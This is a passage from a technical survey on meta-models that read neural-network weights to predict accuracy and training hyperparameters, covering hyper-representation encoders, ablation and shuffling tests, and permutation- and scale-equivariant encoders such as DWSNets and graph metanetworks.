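Eilertsen and colleagues trained window classifiers for 11 of the 12 settings, leaving out the learning rate, which was the only continuous one.

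### Why settings leave traces

A trained weight is its starting value plus the sum of all its updates. Whether the starting value remains visible depends on which of the two is larger. Suppose each of 10,000 steps moves a weight by 0.001 in a random direction. The typical total movement is √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. If the weights in a layer start with a standard deviation of 1, they end with one of √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, and the initial distribution is almost intact. A Glorot layer with 128 inputs and 64 outputs starts with a standard deviation of about 0.1 and ends at about 0.14, so training has overwritten much more of it. (Real updates are not random, but this gives an idea of the scale.)

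Constant initialization can leave an even clearer mark. Two filters in the same layer start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, so they receive identical updates and, in exact arithmetic, would stay identical throughout training. Dropout could make them differ, but in these networks it acts only on the fully connected layers.

Optimizers differ in how far they move each weight. Plain SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam and RMSProp also divide by a running average of the gradient's size, which gives relatively larger steps to weights with small or rare gradients. If one weight has a gradient of 1 at every step and another has a gradient of 1 at every hundredth step and zero otherwise, SGD moves the second weight a hundredth as far as the first, while Adam with its usual constants moves it about a tenth as far. The two optimizers therefore produce different distributions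 of weights even if both runs reach the same accuracy. The effect should be easiest to see in weights that start at zero, and most of the SVM's evidence about the optimizer did come from the biases of the convolutional layers.

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step. Under SGD with learning rate η and decay λ, decay alone multiplies each weight by (1 − ηλ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−ηλn) over n steps. For η = 0.01 and n = 10,000, a decay of 10⁻² shrinks a weight to 37% of its size, while a decay of 10⁻⁴ shrinks it only to 99%. In about two thirds of the networks in the Small CNN Zoo, λ is below 10⁻⁴ and has little effect on the weights.

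### An encoder trained without labels

The main evidence on learning rate and training stage comes from *Hyper-Representations* by Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021). They trained an encoder to compress a network's weights into a shorter vector, without giving the encoder the network's settings or accuracy. They then tested which properties a linear model could predict from that vector.

The encoder is a transformer. It takes all the incoming weights of one neuron or filter as one unit of input, compares the units with each other through several layers, and collects the result in an extra unit that becomes the summary z. Two objectives shape z:

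- *Reconstruction.* A decoder has to rebuild the original weights from z, and the loss L_MSE is its mean squared error.
- *Contrast.* The team makes two altered copies of each network. The encoder has to give copies of the same network similar summaries and copies of different networks dissimilar ones.

For a copy i and its partner j, the contrastive loss is

L_c = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/T) ].

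Here sim is the cosine similarity (computed after a small extra network has processed the summaries), k runs over all other copies in the batch, and T is a constant. In a batch of two networks, each copy is compared with the other copy of the same network and with both copies of the other network. With T = 1, if the similarity is 0.9 to the copy of the same network and 0.1 to the other two, the fraction is 0.53 and the loss is 0.64. If all three similarities are 0.1, the fraction falls to 0.33 and the loss rises to 1.10. The total loss is βL_MSE + (1 − β)L_c, where β sets the balance between the two terms.

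The most important alteration was to reorder the neurons, so that the encoder learned about permutation symmetry from examples. The team also set random stretches of the weights to zero. On a zoo of tiny networks, the reconstruction R² for unseen networks was 0.49 without alterations, 0.73 with reordering, and 0.84 with both.

Good reconstruction did not guarantee a useful summary. On the same zoo, an encoder trained only to reconstruct weights achieved a reconstruction R² of 0.96, but a linear model predicted accuracy from its summaries with an R² of only 0.69. Adding a contrastive objective lowered the reconstruction R² to 0.84 and raised the R² for predicting accuracy to 0.90.

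*Hyper-Representations* (2024), a later work with the same main title, describes also using the approach to generate new networks, which is possible because the decoder turns a vector back into weights.

### Scores for learning rate and training stage

Schürholt and colleagues tested the encoder on the four collections of the Small CNN Zoo, using nine checkpoints from each run, and on several zoos of their own. They kept all checkpoints from a run in the same split. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the four Small CNN Zoo collections, all with a linear model as the final step.

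| Target | Raw weights | Layer statistics | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch (R²) | 0.23–0.27 | 0.30–0.38 | 0.50–0.53 |
| Learning rate (R²) | 0.25–0.34 | 0.32–0.36 | 0.37–0.49 |
| Weight decay (R²) | 0.09–0.13 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.20–0.28 |
| Dropout rate (R²) | 0.09–0.29 | 0.15–0.21 | 0.23–0.38 |
| Share of training images (R²) | 0.03–0.08 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.16–0.35 |
| Test accuracy (R²) | 0.71–0.81 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.91–0.96 |
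| Generalization gap (R²) | 0.23–0.48 | 0.24–0.42 | 0.27–0.49 |
| Activation (chance 50%) | 87–90% | 79–82% | 87–90% |
| Initialization (chance 20%) | 91–96% | 72–77% | 81–87% |
| Optimizer (chance 33%) | 73–80% | 65–68% | 66–73% |

The encoder beats the layer statistics on every row, but its scores for epoch and learning rate are modest. At an R² of 0.5, the typical error is about 70% of the target's standard deviation.

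The comparison also somewhat favors the encoder, which can combine weights in complicated ways before its output goes into the linear model, while the layer statistics go in directly. Boosted trees on almost the same statistics predicted the final accuracies in this zoo better than the encoder predicts accuracy here, and they might narrow the gap on learning rate and epoch too.

Raw weights do best on initialization and optimizer, surprisingly, given how badly they do elsewhere. This is probably because the networks in the Small CNN Zoo share a random seed, which helps a linear model on raw weights just as the repeated seeds did in *Model Zoos*. To check this, the team trained small MNIST zoos with shared and with random seeds, and raw weights were much worse at predicting the initialization scheme when the seeds were random.

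The optimizer classifiers may recognise SGD but only guess between Adam and RMSProp, which scale their updates in much the same way. This would give an accuracy of 67%, almost exactly the score obtained from the layer statistics.

### Training directly on the settings

An encoder trained without labels has no particular reason to keep information about the learning rate, so its scores are a lower bound on what the weights contain. Dordevic took the same encoder architecture and trained it separately for each target, with labels. On the MNIST part of the Small CNN Zoo this gave much better results:

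| Target | Encoder without labels | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch (R²) | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Learning rate (R²) | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Share of training images (R²) | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Test accuracy (R²) | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Activation | 89% | 90% |
| Initialization | 81% | 95% |
| Optimizer | 66% | 99.7% |

Scores for dropout and weight decay also improved, to between 0.53 and 0.60. (The dissertation swaps the earlier scores for these two settings, so it may have swapped its own as well.) The optimizer result shows that Adam and RMSProp can be told apart from the weights, at least when all networks share a seed.

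Shared seeds are unrealistic, so Dordevic also used a zoo from the 2022 *Model Zoos* collection in which the seeds vary. Accuracy remained easy to predict (R² 0.96), but the R² for epoch fell to 0.23, and the meta-model identified the initialization scheme in only 63% of cases. The seeds may not be the only cause, since this experiment had 6,500 training examples and the other had nearly 190,000. Pretraining the meta-model to fill in a hidden fifth of each network's weights raised the R² for epoch to 0.36 and the accuracy for initialization to 72%.

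Properties of the training data can be harder still to recover. Dordevic trained networks on nine of the ten MNIST digits and had the meta-model predict which digit was missing. It was right 94% of the time when the networks' outputs were always in the same order, but only 38% when their order was random. Giving the meta-model more data can help a lot. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) trained a meta-model on 60,000 networks and many reordered copies of them. It identified, with 71% accuracy, which of 1,000 kinds of image a network had learned to recognise. According to Atkinson, Lauro Langosco and colleagues used meta-models in 2023 to detect trojans (hidden malicious behaviour) in image models, and to recover the source code of small programs that a compiler had turned into transformer weights.

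### When different settings give the same weights

Dordevic points out that runs with different hyperparameters can converge to the same minimum and end with similar weights, in which case even a perfect meta-model can't tell the settings apart. The clearest example is the trade-off between learning rate and number of steps.

Take a model with one weight w and the loss L(w) = (w − 1)²/2. The gradient is w − 1, so each step of gradient descent subtracts η(w − 1) from w, and the distance to the solution shrinks by a factor of 1 − η. Starting from w = 0, the weight after n steps is

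wₙ = 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ.

In all four of these runs, ηn = 1:

| Learning rate η | Steps n | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.6321 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.6323 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.6340 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.7500 |

The first three runs end at nearly the same weight, although their learning rates differ by a factor of 100. A final weight of 0.632 implies that ηn is about 1, but it doesn't determine η and n separately. Only the last run, which takes very large steps, ends at a noticeably different weight.

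The same holds for any network trained by gradient descent with small enough steps. Training then closely follows the gradient-flow path dw/ds = −∇L(w), and the product s = ηn determines how far along it the network has moved. Once training has converged, even this product can't be recovered from the weights. In the example, s = 10 gives a weight of 0.99995 and s = 20 gives a weight about 20,000 times closer to 1, but random variation in real training would easily hide the difference.

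This may explain a result in the 2021 study by Schürholt and colleagues. In a zoo of 100-weight networks that differ only in their seed, layer statistics predict the epoch with an R² of 0.96. In a similar zoo where the activation, initialization and learning rate also vary, the R² drops to 0.16, and the encoder reaches at most 0.17. The learning rates in that zoo are 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, so a network after one epoch at the highest rate may look much like one after ten epochs at the middle rate. These networks were trained with Adam, for which this trade-off between learning rate and epochs holds only roughly.

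A zoo can also make the learning rate η seem easier to recover than it is. If every network in the zoo trains for the same number of steps n, the meta-model can estimate η from how far training has progressed. It would then fail on a network trained for an unknown number of steps.

Batch size is tied to the learning rate in a similar way. A run of E epochs on N images with batch size B takes n = EN/B steps, so ηn = EN · η/B. Near a minimum, the random choice of batches makes the weights fluctuate. In the one-weight example, if the gradient varies between single images with variance σ², the variance of w is about ησ²/(2B) for small η. Both ηn and this variance depend on η and B only through η/B, so a run with η = 0.001 and B = 32 looks much like one with η = 0.002 and B = 64. In Eilertsen and colleagues' zoo, the learning rate varies by a factor of 25 and the batch size by only a factor of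 8, which would help explain why batch size was so hard to recover. However, two of their three optimizers are adaptive and follow this rule less closely.

None of this limits the prediction of accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the final weights and the data. This fits the scores above, where the same summaries reach an R² of at least 0.91 for accuracy but at most 0.49 for the learning rate.

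## Ablations and perturbations: which signals the predictors use

A high score doesn't show which weights a meta-model relies on, so researchers have given meta-models only part of the weights, altered the weights to see how the predictions change, and checked which inputs count most in the fitted meta-model. The results suggest that the final layer and the biases are important signals, and that accuracy predictors depend more on the distribution of the weights than on how the weights are arranged.

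### Accuracy from a single layer

Unterthiner and colleagues refitted their boosted trees on the raw weights of one layer at a time. They also tried the statistics of the final layer alone, and of the first and final layers together. The R² scores on the test networks were:

| Input | Numbers per network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1, raw | 160 | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.959 | 0.936 |
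| Convolution 2, raw | 2,320 | 0.966 | 0.975 | 0.926 | 0.895 |
| Convolution 3, raw | 2,320 | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.928 | 0.900 |
| Final layer, raw | 170 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| All layers, raw | 4,970 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| Final layer, statistics | 14 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| First and final layers, statistics | 28 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| All layers, statistics | 56 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |

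The 170 weights of the final layer predict accuracy almost as well as all 4,970 weights. When the predictor is a neural network, they predict it better, with an R² of 0.968 against 0.954 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 against 0.931 on SVHN. The shorter input is easier to learn from, as with the layer statistics.

The scores for the middle layers are more surprising. The second convolution alone gives an R² of at least 0.895, even though no middle layer determines a network's accuracy by itself, because the layer after it could be well trained or full of random numbers. Training must link the layers, since the same settings shape all of them and a failed run probably affects several at once. A predictor can use this link without any information about how the layers work together.

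For the final layer, the 14 statistics do worse than the raw weights, although statistics do better for the network as a whole. One possible reason is that the statistics discard the order of the outputs, which, unlike that of the hidden filters, is fixed: the third output stands for the same class in every network. Adding the first layer's statistics raises the R² on CIFAR-10 from 0.941 to 0.971. Adding the middle layers raises it to 0.984, which removes almost half of the remaining squared error.

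### The range of the biases

When the trees are given all the raw weights, they use final-layer weights most often, and that layer's biases slightly more than its other weights. Unterthiner and colleagues had noticed a link between bias range and accuracy. To show it, they plotted each CIFAR-10 network by the range (largest minus smallest) of its first-layer biases and of its final-layer biases.

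Most networks trained with plain SGD lie along a line in this plot, and they perform worse than those trained with Adam or RMSProp. The Adam and RMSProp networks form two groups. The accurate group has a wide range in both layers, while the group near chance has a narrow range in the final layer. The largest final bias separates these groups perfectly, since it is below 0.1 in the failed networks and above 0.1 in all the others.

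All biases in this zoo start at zero, so their range partly depends on how far training has moved them. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, may explain why they would hardly move in a failed run. The gradient for the bias of output k is the average of pₖ − yₖ over the images, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for images of that class and 0 for the rest. Suppose a network assigns each class a probability of 0.1 for every image. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so yₖ also averages 0.1 and the gradient is zero. The output biases then only jitter a little from batch to batch.

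By the same argument, the threshold of 0.1 should not work on SVHN, where one class makes up 19% of the images and the others about 9% each. A network that ignores its input does best on SVHN by giving each class a probability equal to its share of the images, which requires one final bias to exceed the others by about ln(0.19/0.09) ≈ 0.75. Its largest bias would then be well above 0.1, even though the network has learned nothing about images. Unterthiner and colleagues report the threshold only for CIFAR-10, and they offer the bias ranges as a source of hypotheses, without claiming that they have any particular significance.

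There is some indirect evidence that movement is easier to read than position. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, studied large image networks that had started from the same pretrained weights and then trained further on different sets of classes. Their meta-model reads one layer and predicts which classes were in the training data. They compared its accuracy (in percent) after subtracting different matrices from that layer:

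| Subtracted from the weights | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| Random matrix of the same size as the pretrained weights | 91.2 | 92.3 | 82.5 | 76.8 |
| Pretrained weights | 96.8 | 95.9 | 83.8 | 77.9 |
| Average of the further-trained networks | 95.4 | 95.5 | 84.8 | 77.8 |

(The last three columns are vision transformers that differ in their pretraining.)

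Subtracting the same matrix from every network can't add information, so the gain must come from making the changes easier to learn from. Biases that start at zero need no subtraction, because their values already equal their change during training. The filter weights in the Small CNN Zoo start at random values, which obscure how much they have changed. But the comparison is loose, since Shin and colleagues predict training data rather than accuracy, and subtracting the pretrained weights gives no gain for the DINO networks.

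### Shuffling the weights

Unterthiner and colleagues also altered the weights of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test networks and measured how much the predictions changed. The predictor was the boosted trees fitted on all raw weights. Shuffling the entire list changed the predicted accuracy by 11.0 percentage points on average. Shuffling within layers had these effects, also in percentage points:

| What they shuffled | Biases and other weights separately | Mixed together |
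|---|---|---|
| The three convolutional layers | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| The final layer | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| All four layers | 6.7 | 8.9 |

For comparison, accuracies in this collection have a standard deviation of about 12 points, and the predictor's typical error is about 2 points. Shuffling the convolutional layers therefore changes the predictions by less than this typical error, as long as biases and other weights stay separate.

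These shuffles scatter individual weights instead of moving whole filters, so the stable predictions are not evidence that the trees learned permutation symmetry. Unterthiner and colleagues did not measure the true accuracy after shuffling, but a good network would probably drop to about 10%, yet its predicted accuracy hardly changes. The trees may make little use of the convolutional layers, or they may use only features that shuffling preserves, such as the typical size of the weights. In either case, the prediction depends very little on what the filters detect.

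The mixed shuffles give more evidence that biases matter. The convolutional layers have only 48 biases among 4,800 numbers, so mixing replaces nearly every bias with an ordinary weight but hardly alters the rest. This raises the change in the predictions from 1.3 to 3.1 points.

### Why the scaling test is hard to interpret

In another test, Unterthiner and colleagues multiplied every weight and bias by the same positive factor, which they assumed would leave a ReLU network's accuracy unchanged. Factors of 0.1 and 0.001 changed the predicted accuracy by 11.4 and 13.5 points on average, while factors of 2, 10 and 100 changed it by 4.0 to 4.7 points. They conclude that the predictor is invariant to factors above 1 but not to smaller ones.

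The premise is generally false for networks with biases. A two-layer ReLU network computes the class scores

W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

After multiplying everything by c, the scores are

cW₂ ReLU(cW₁x + cb₁) + cb₂ = c² · W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + c · b₂.

The first term grows by a factor of c² but the final biases only by c, so a different class can get the highest score. For example, suppose a network has one hidden neuron, which computes h = ReLU(2x − 1), and two classes, A and B, with scores 3h and h + 1.

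| Change | h at x = 1 | Score A | Score B | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Everything × 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.11 | B |
| Everything × 10 | 10 | 300 | 110 | A |
| Everything × 0.1, but final biases × 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | A |

The prediction stays the same in the last row because the final biases scale by c². With more layers, the biases of layer ℓ must scale by c^ℓ. The networks in the zoo have four layers, so multiplying everything by 0.1 leaves the final biases 1,000 times too large relative to the rest of the scores. The network would then predict the class with the largest final bias for almost every image, and a good network's accuracy would fall to about 10%. With c = 10, the final biases become 1,000 times too small, which may do less harm.

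The premise also fails for the half of the zoo that uses tanh, which lacks scale symmetry even without biases. Large scaling factors push tanh's outputs towards −1 or 1, and small ones make it almost linear.

So a large change in the prediction after scaling by 0.1 could be correct, if the predictions fell for networks that the scaling had ruined. The paper reports only the size of the changes, not their direction or the true accuracies, so the test can't show whether the trees learned scale symmetry.

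A simpler explanation for the pattern may be that trees compare each weight with fixed thresholds. Multiplying by 10 or 100 pushes most weights beyond the outermost threshold, so the two factors have nearly the same effect. Multiplying by 0.1 can bring the final biases below 0.1, where the failed Adam and RMSProp runs lie.

A proper test would scale the biases of layer ℓ by c^ℓ in ReLU networks and reorder whole filters consistently across layers. The team did neither. Encoders with built-in symmetries pass such tests by design.

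### Where training settings leave traces

For training settings, the best evidence comes from the linear SVMs of Eilertsen and colleagues, which predict a setting from 480 layer statistics. A statistic with a large coefficient strongly influences the classification, but coefficients are comparable only between statistics of similar spread, and the influence of correlated statistics can be split across their coefficients.

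The percentiles of the convolutional layers' biases have the largest coefficients for predicting the optimizer. For the activation function, the largest coefficients belong to the running means that batch normalization stores in the fully connected layers. This makes sense because a sigmoid's outputs are always positive, while tanh outputs can average zero, so the next layer receives values with a different mean. The dataset is easiest to identify from the extreme differences between neighbouring weights in the first layer's filters, which Eilertsen and colleagues link to how strongly the filters respond to edges in the images. No group of features stands out for initialization, probably because it affects the filters and weight matrices of every layer.

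To see where and when each trace appears, they also mapped the accuracy of their deep window classifiers across positions in the weight list and across training checkpoints. For initialization, accuracy falls fastest in the first layers and the last one or two as training proceeds, so training seems to overwrite the starting weights there first. Even the lowest accuracy is high enough to identify the initialization easily. For the optimizer, accuracy is fairly even across the network, with a peak near the first layers.

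Some settings leave traces in layers they don't apply to. For example, a classifier can partly recognise the convolutional layers' filter size from the fully connected layers alone.

Eilertsen and colleagues trained the window classifiers only on the last two checkpoints of each run, so low accuracy at the early checkpoints in these maps is ambiguous. It could mean that the setting has not yet left a trace in the weights, or that its trace looks different from the one in later checkpoints.

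### Why removing the biases hardly matters

The SVM relies on biases to recognise the optimizer, but biases seem unimportant in another experiment. Eilertsen and colleagues removed the biases and batch-normalization values from the weight lists given to trained window classifiers and found no significant loss of accuracy.

Both results can be true because the classifiers receive different inputs. The convolutional layers in the fixed architecture have only 56 biases among 16,880 numbers. The SVM receives separate statistics for these biases, so the other weights don't obscure them. A window classifier receives 5,000 consecutive weights, nearly all from filters or weight matrices, and has to recognise the optimizer from those. The optimizer evidently has a detectable effect on both the biases and the other weights. Large coefficients show which features a linear classifier uses when it has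 all of them, but not how well it would do without those features. Refitting the SVM without the bias statistics would test this. The removal experiment also used a preliminary zoo with less varied settings, so its results may not fully apply to the main one.

Batch normalization makes the biases an even stranger source of evidence. It subtracts the average from each neuron's values before the activation. If z is such a value and b the bias, the result is

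(z + b) − (mean(z) + b) = z − mean(z),

so the bias cancels out. It has no effect on the loss, and its gradient is zero in exact arithmetic. Real computers make small rounding errors, however, and optimizers treat these differently. With plain SGD, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ moves a bias 100 million times less than a gradient of 1. Adam divides by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant, here 10⁻⁸, so a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸ still produces a step half as large as a steady gradient of 1. Adam may therefore move these biases noticeably while SGD leaves them close to zero. Eilertsen and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the SVM recognises the optimizer partly from numbers that have no influence on what the network computes.

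### Possible shortcuts

An accuracy predictor could score well by detecting something that only correlates with accuracy in its zoo, most obviously whether a training run failed. *Inferring Convolutional Neural Networks' accuracies from their architectural characterizations* (2020) handles this by first classifying networks as broken or healthy, with a cutoff of 10.05% accuracy, and then fitting a separate regression to the healthy ones. Its inputs are architectural features, not weights, but the same design would work for weights. It would show how much of a score comes from spotting failures, and the regression would have to learn differences among successful networks.

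The predictors might also detect which optimizer was used, since the SGD networks on CIFAR-10 do worse than the others. This could help in combination with other settings, but it can't produce a high score by itself because no single hyperparameter predicts accuracy well in the Small CNN Zoo.

Ma and colleagues removed this shortcut by using the same optimizer throughout their zoos of image classifiers. Learning rate, weight decay, dropout, initialization scale, training time and the share of the training data still varied, so a meta-model could rely on those. To check for this in predictions across widths, they trained networks with the same 200 combinations of settings at each width and calculated Kendall's τ between the accuracies at the narrowest width and those at each larger one. This baseline measures how well the accuracies of narrow networks predict the ranking of wide networks trained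 with the same settings, without using the wide networks' weights. A meta-model that does no better may only be recovering the settings. The baseline can't test predictions at the narrowest width, where it would compare the accuracies with themselves.

Predictors can also use training stage as a shortcut. In the 2021 *Hyper-Representations* study, the mean weight correlates strongly with accuracy across the checkpoints of an MNIST zoo where only the random seed varies, but this correlation disappears in a zoo with varied hyperparameters. When all runs develop in much the same way, any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy, whether or not it affects accuracy.

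The last candidate is training accuracy, which is nearly identical to test accuracy in the Small CNN Zoo. To separate the two, Unterthiner and colleagues applied a predictor fitted on the CIFAR-10 zoo to larger networks (ResNet-32) that can overfit. There were 72 networks at each of three widths, and the predictor used only the statistics of the final layer. Kendall's τ was:

| Comparison | Width ×1 | Width ×2 | Width ×4 |
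|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions and training accuracy | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Predictions and test accuracy | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Training accuracy and test accuracy | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

For unrelated rankings of 72 networks, τ has a standard error of about 0.08, so the differences at the two smaller widths are too small to mean much. At the largest width, the predictions follow training accuracy more closely than test accuracy, with a τ of 0.50 against 0.32. The two accuracies also agree least at this width, which makes them easiest to tell apart. Unterthiner and colleagues take the results as a hint that their predictors may use training accuracy as a shortcut.

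## Encoders built to respect the symmetries of network weights

An ordinary meta-model that reads flattened weights has to learn from examples that the order of the hidden neurons doesn't matter. A single layer of 16 neurons has 16! (about 21 trillion) equivalent orderings, and a zoo contains only one of them for each network. What the meta-model learns about a neuron in the third position doesn't carry over to the same neuron in the ninth, so it needs far more training networks than it would if it treated all orderings alike. Since 2023, several teams have designed encoders that guarantee the same prediction for all equivalent orderings.

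### Two cheaper remedies

Layer statistics avoid the problem, but they discard which weights belong to which neuron. In these two small weight matrices, each row holds the incoming weights of one neuron:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Row means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix A | 1, 3 | 5, 11 | 2 and 8 |
| Matrix B | 1, 11 | 5, 3 | 6 and 4 |

Both matrices contain the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 11, so their layer statistics are identical. But the two neurons' average weights differ much more in A than in B.

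The other remedy is to train on randomly permuted copies of each network, as Schürholt and colleagues did. This keeps all the information, but the number of possible orderings is the product of the factorials of the network's layer widths, so covering them can take vastly more computation. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (2024) raises this objection.

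In *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023) measured how much permuted copies help. They used implicit neural representations, small networks that each store one picture by mapping each pixel's coordinates to its brightness. The meta-model had to recognise the handwritten digit in the picture from the weights alone. An ordinary network that read the flattened weights got 18% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Adding permuted copies to the training data raised this to 29%. Reordering the neurons beforehand to match the networks as closely as possible gave 59%, and an encoder with built-in permutation symmetry gave 86%. Accuracy prediction should benefit much less, because layer statistics already predict accuracy well.

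### A layer for one weight matrix

Encoders of the last kind consist of equivariant layers. Let W be the weight matrix between two hidden layers, with a row for each neuron of the later layer and a column for each neuron of the earlier one. A linear layer of the meta-model computes a new matrix Y of the same shape:

Y_jk = Σ_pq θ_(jk,pq) W_pq.

For a 16 × 16 matrix, this takes 256² = 65,536 coefficients θ. Equivariance requires that reordering the rows or columns of W reorders those of Y in the same way. The coefficient that links W_pq to Y_jk then can't depend on which rows and columns these are, because any row could have been any other. It can depend only on whether the two entries share a row or a column, which leaves four cases:

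- α if they are the same entry
- β if they are different entries in the same row
- γ if they are different entries in the same column
- δ if they share neither

Let R_j, C_k and T be the sums over row j, column k and the whole matrix. Then

Y_jk = αW_jk + β(R_j − W_jk) + γ(C_k − W_jk) + δ(T − R_j − C_k + W_jk).

Collecting terms, and replacing the sums with means, gives

Y_jk = a · W_jk + b · (mean of row j) + c · (mean of column k) + d · (mean of W).

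The layer needs just four coefficients, whatever the size of the matrix.

Take matrix A with a = 1, b = 2, c = −1 and d = 1. Its row means are 2 and 8, its column means 3 and 7, and its overall mean 5. The top left entry becomes 1 + 2 · 2 − 3 + 5 = 7. Swapping the two neurons swaps the rows of the output and changes nothing else:

| | Rows of W | Rows of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | (1, 3) and (5, 11) | (7, 5) and (23, 25) |
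| Neurons swapped | (5, 11) and (1, 3) | (23, 25) and (7, 5) |

In practice each entry has several features instead of one number, and the four coefficients become small matrices. This also handles convolutional filters. Reordering the nine weights in a 3 × 3 filter changes what it detects, so they become nine features of a single entry.

### Tying neighbouring layers together

A hidden neuron appears in two weight matrices. Its incoming weights form a row of one matrix and its outgoing weights form a column of the next, so reordering the neurons moves both together. The equivariant layer can use this link. The new value of W^(i)_jk, the weight from neuron k to neuron j, may also include

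- the mean of column j of W^(i+1), which holds the outgoing weights of neuron j
- the mean of row k of W^(i−1), which holds the incoming weights of neuron k
- the overall mean of every other matrix in the network

More distant layers contribute only their overall means, because their neurons can change order independently of j and k. Biases get similar terms.

Navon and colleagues were the first to work out every linear layer with this symmetry, and named the resulting encoders DWSNets. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, derived a mathematically equivalent layer and a variant with fewer coefficients. The two differ in how they handle a network's inputs and outputs, which have a fixed order. The full version gives each input and output its own coefficients, so the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of inputs and outputs.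 The smaller version treats inputs and outputs as interchangeable, like hidden neurons, and adds a position label to each so that the encoder can still tell them apart. Its number of coefficients depends on the network's depth but not its width. An unrestricted linear layer for the 4,970 weights of a network in the Small CNN Zoo would need about 25 million coefficients for each pair of input and output features.

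To predict accuracy, the encoder must output a single number. Zhou and colleagues average each weight matrix and each bias vector over all its neurons, then feed these averages to an ordinary network. The averages don't depend on the order of the neurons, so the prediction doesn't either.

Without nonlinear functions between its layers, the encoder would predict from the layer means alone. In the example above, the mean of Y is 15 in either order, which is the mean of W multiplied by a + b + c + d = 3. Suppose instead that one layer computes the row means and the encoder squares them before averaging. Matrix A gives (2² + 8²)/2 = 34 and matrix B gives (6² + 4²)/2 = 26, so the encoder can distinguish the two matrices even though their layer statistics are identical. It can detect the rewiring in Kumar and Najan's test in the same way.

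DWSNets are limited because their layers fit only one architecture. Navon and colleagues also found them complicated to implement and, on some tasks, hard to train.

### Treating a network as a graph

Graph metanetworks get the same symmetry with less effort. Each neuron becomes a node and each weight an edge, and the meta-model is a graph neural network, which updates every node using its neighbours. One round of updates has three steps:

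m_i = Σ_j φ_m(v_i, v_j, e_ij)

v_i ← φ_v(v_i, m_i)

e_ij ← φ_e(v_i, v_j, e_ij)

Here v_i holds the features of node i, e_ij holds those of the edge from j to i, and the three functions φ are small neural networks that all nodes and edges share. A sum over neighbours doesn't depend on their order, so reordering the neurons only relabels the nodes. After several rounds, the meta-model pools the features of all edges or nodes into one vector and bases its prediction on it.

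Message passing can also carry out the input network's forward pass. It does so if φ_m multiplies the sender's value by the weight, and φ_v adds the bias and applies ReLU (at the output node it only adds the bias). For the two-neuron network from the beginning, with an input of 2, the hidden nodes hold 3 and 2 after one round, and the output node holds 10 after the second, which matches the network's output. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* includes such a multiplication in every message because a forward pass consists of the same operation.

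In the graphs, hidden neurons in the same layer share a position label, while each input and output has its own. Without these labels, the graph encoder's accuracy on the digit task fell by 7.5 percentage points. Standardising the data can also break the symmetry. Earlier encoders scaled each position in the weight list separately, although the positions of hidden neurons are arbitrary. To avoid this, the 2024 design uses one mean and one standard deviation per layer.

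*Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) focuses on keeping the graph small. A graph of the full computation would repeat a convolutional filter at every position where it is applied, which is about 1,000 times for a 2 × 2 filter on a 32 × 32 image. The paper's graph has one node per channel and one edge per weight. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, become extra edges with a fixed weight of 1. One graph metanetwork can therefore process networks of different depths, widths and connection patterns, which DWSNets cannot.

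The 2024 graph encoder also has optional probe features. The encoder learns a few artificial inputs, runs them through the network and attaches the resulting activations to the nodes. This improves results on the digit task, but it involves running the network as well as reading its weights, so a high score with probe features is weaker evidence about what can be predicted from the weights alone.

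### Scale symmetry

These encoders still treat a rescaled ReLU network as a different network. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) introduced ScaleGMN, which builds scale symmetry into message passing as well.

One ingredient is normalisation, which replaces a vector x with x/‖x‖. In the rescaling example from the beginning, the first neuron's incoming weight and bias are (2, −1) before rescaling and (20, −10) after, and normalisation turns both pairs into (0.89, −0.45). For tanh networks, where the only scaling symmetry is a change of sign, ScaleGMN instead applies a small network to x and to −x and adds the outputs.

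Normalising everything at the start would discard information that the function depends on, such as how strongly two neurons contribute relative to each other. ScaleGMN therefore lets the features keep their scale until the readout. Its layers have the form

f(x) = Γx ⊙ ρ(x/‖x‖),

where Γ is a learned matrix, ρ a small network and ⊙ multiplication entry by entry. If x grows tenfold, so does Γx, while the second factor stays the same.

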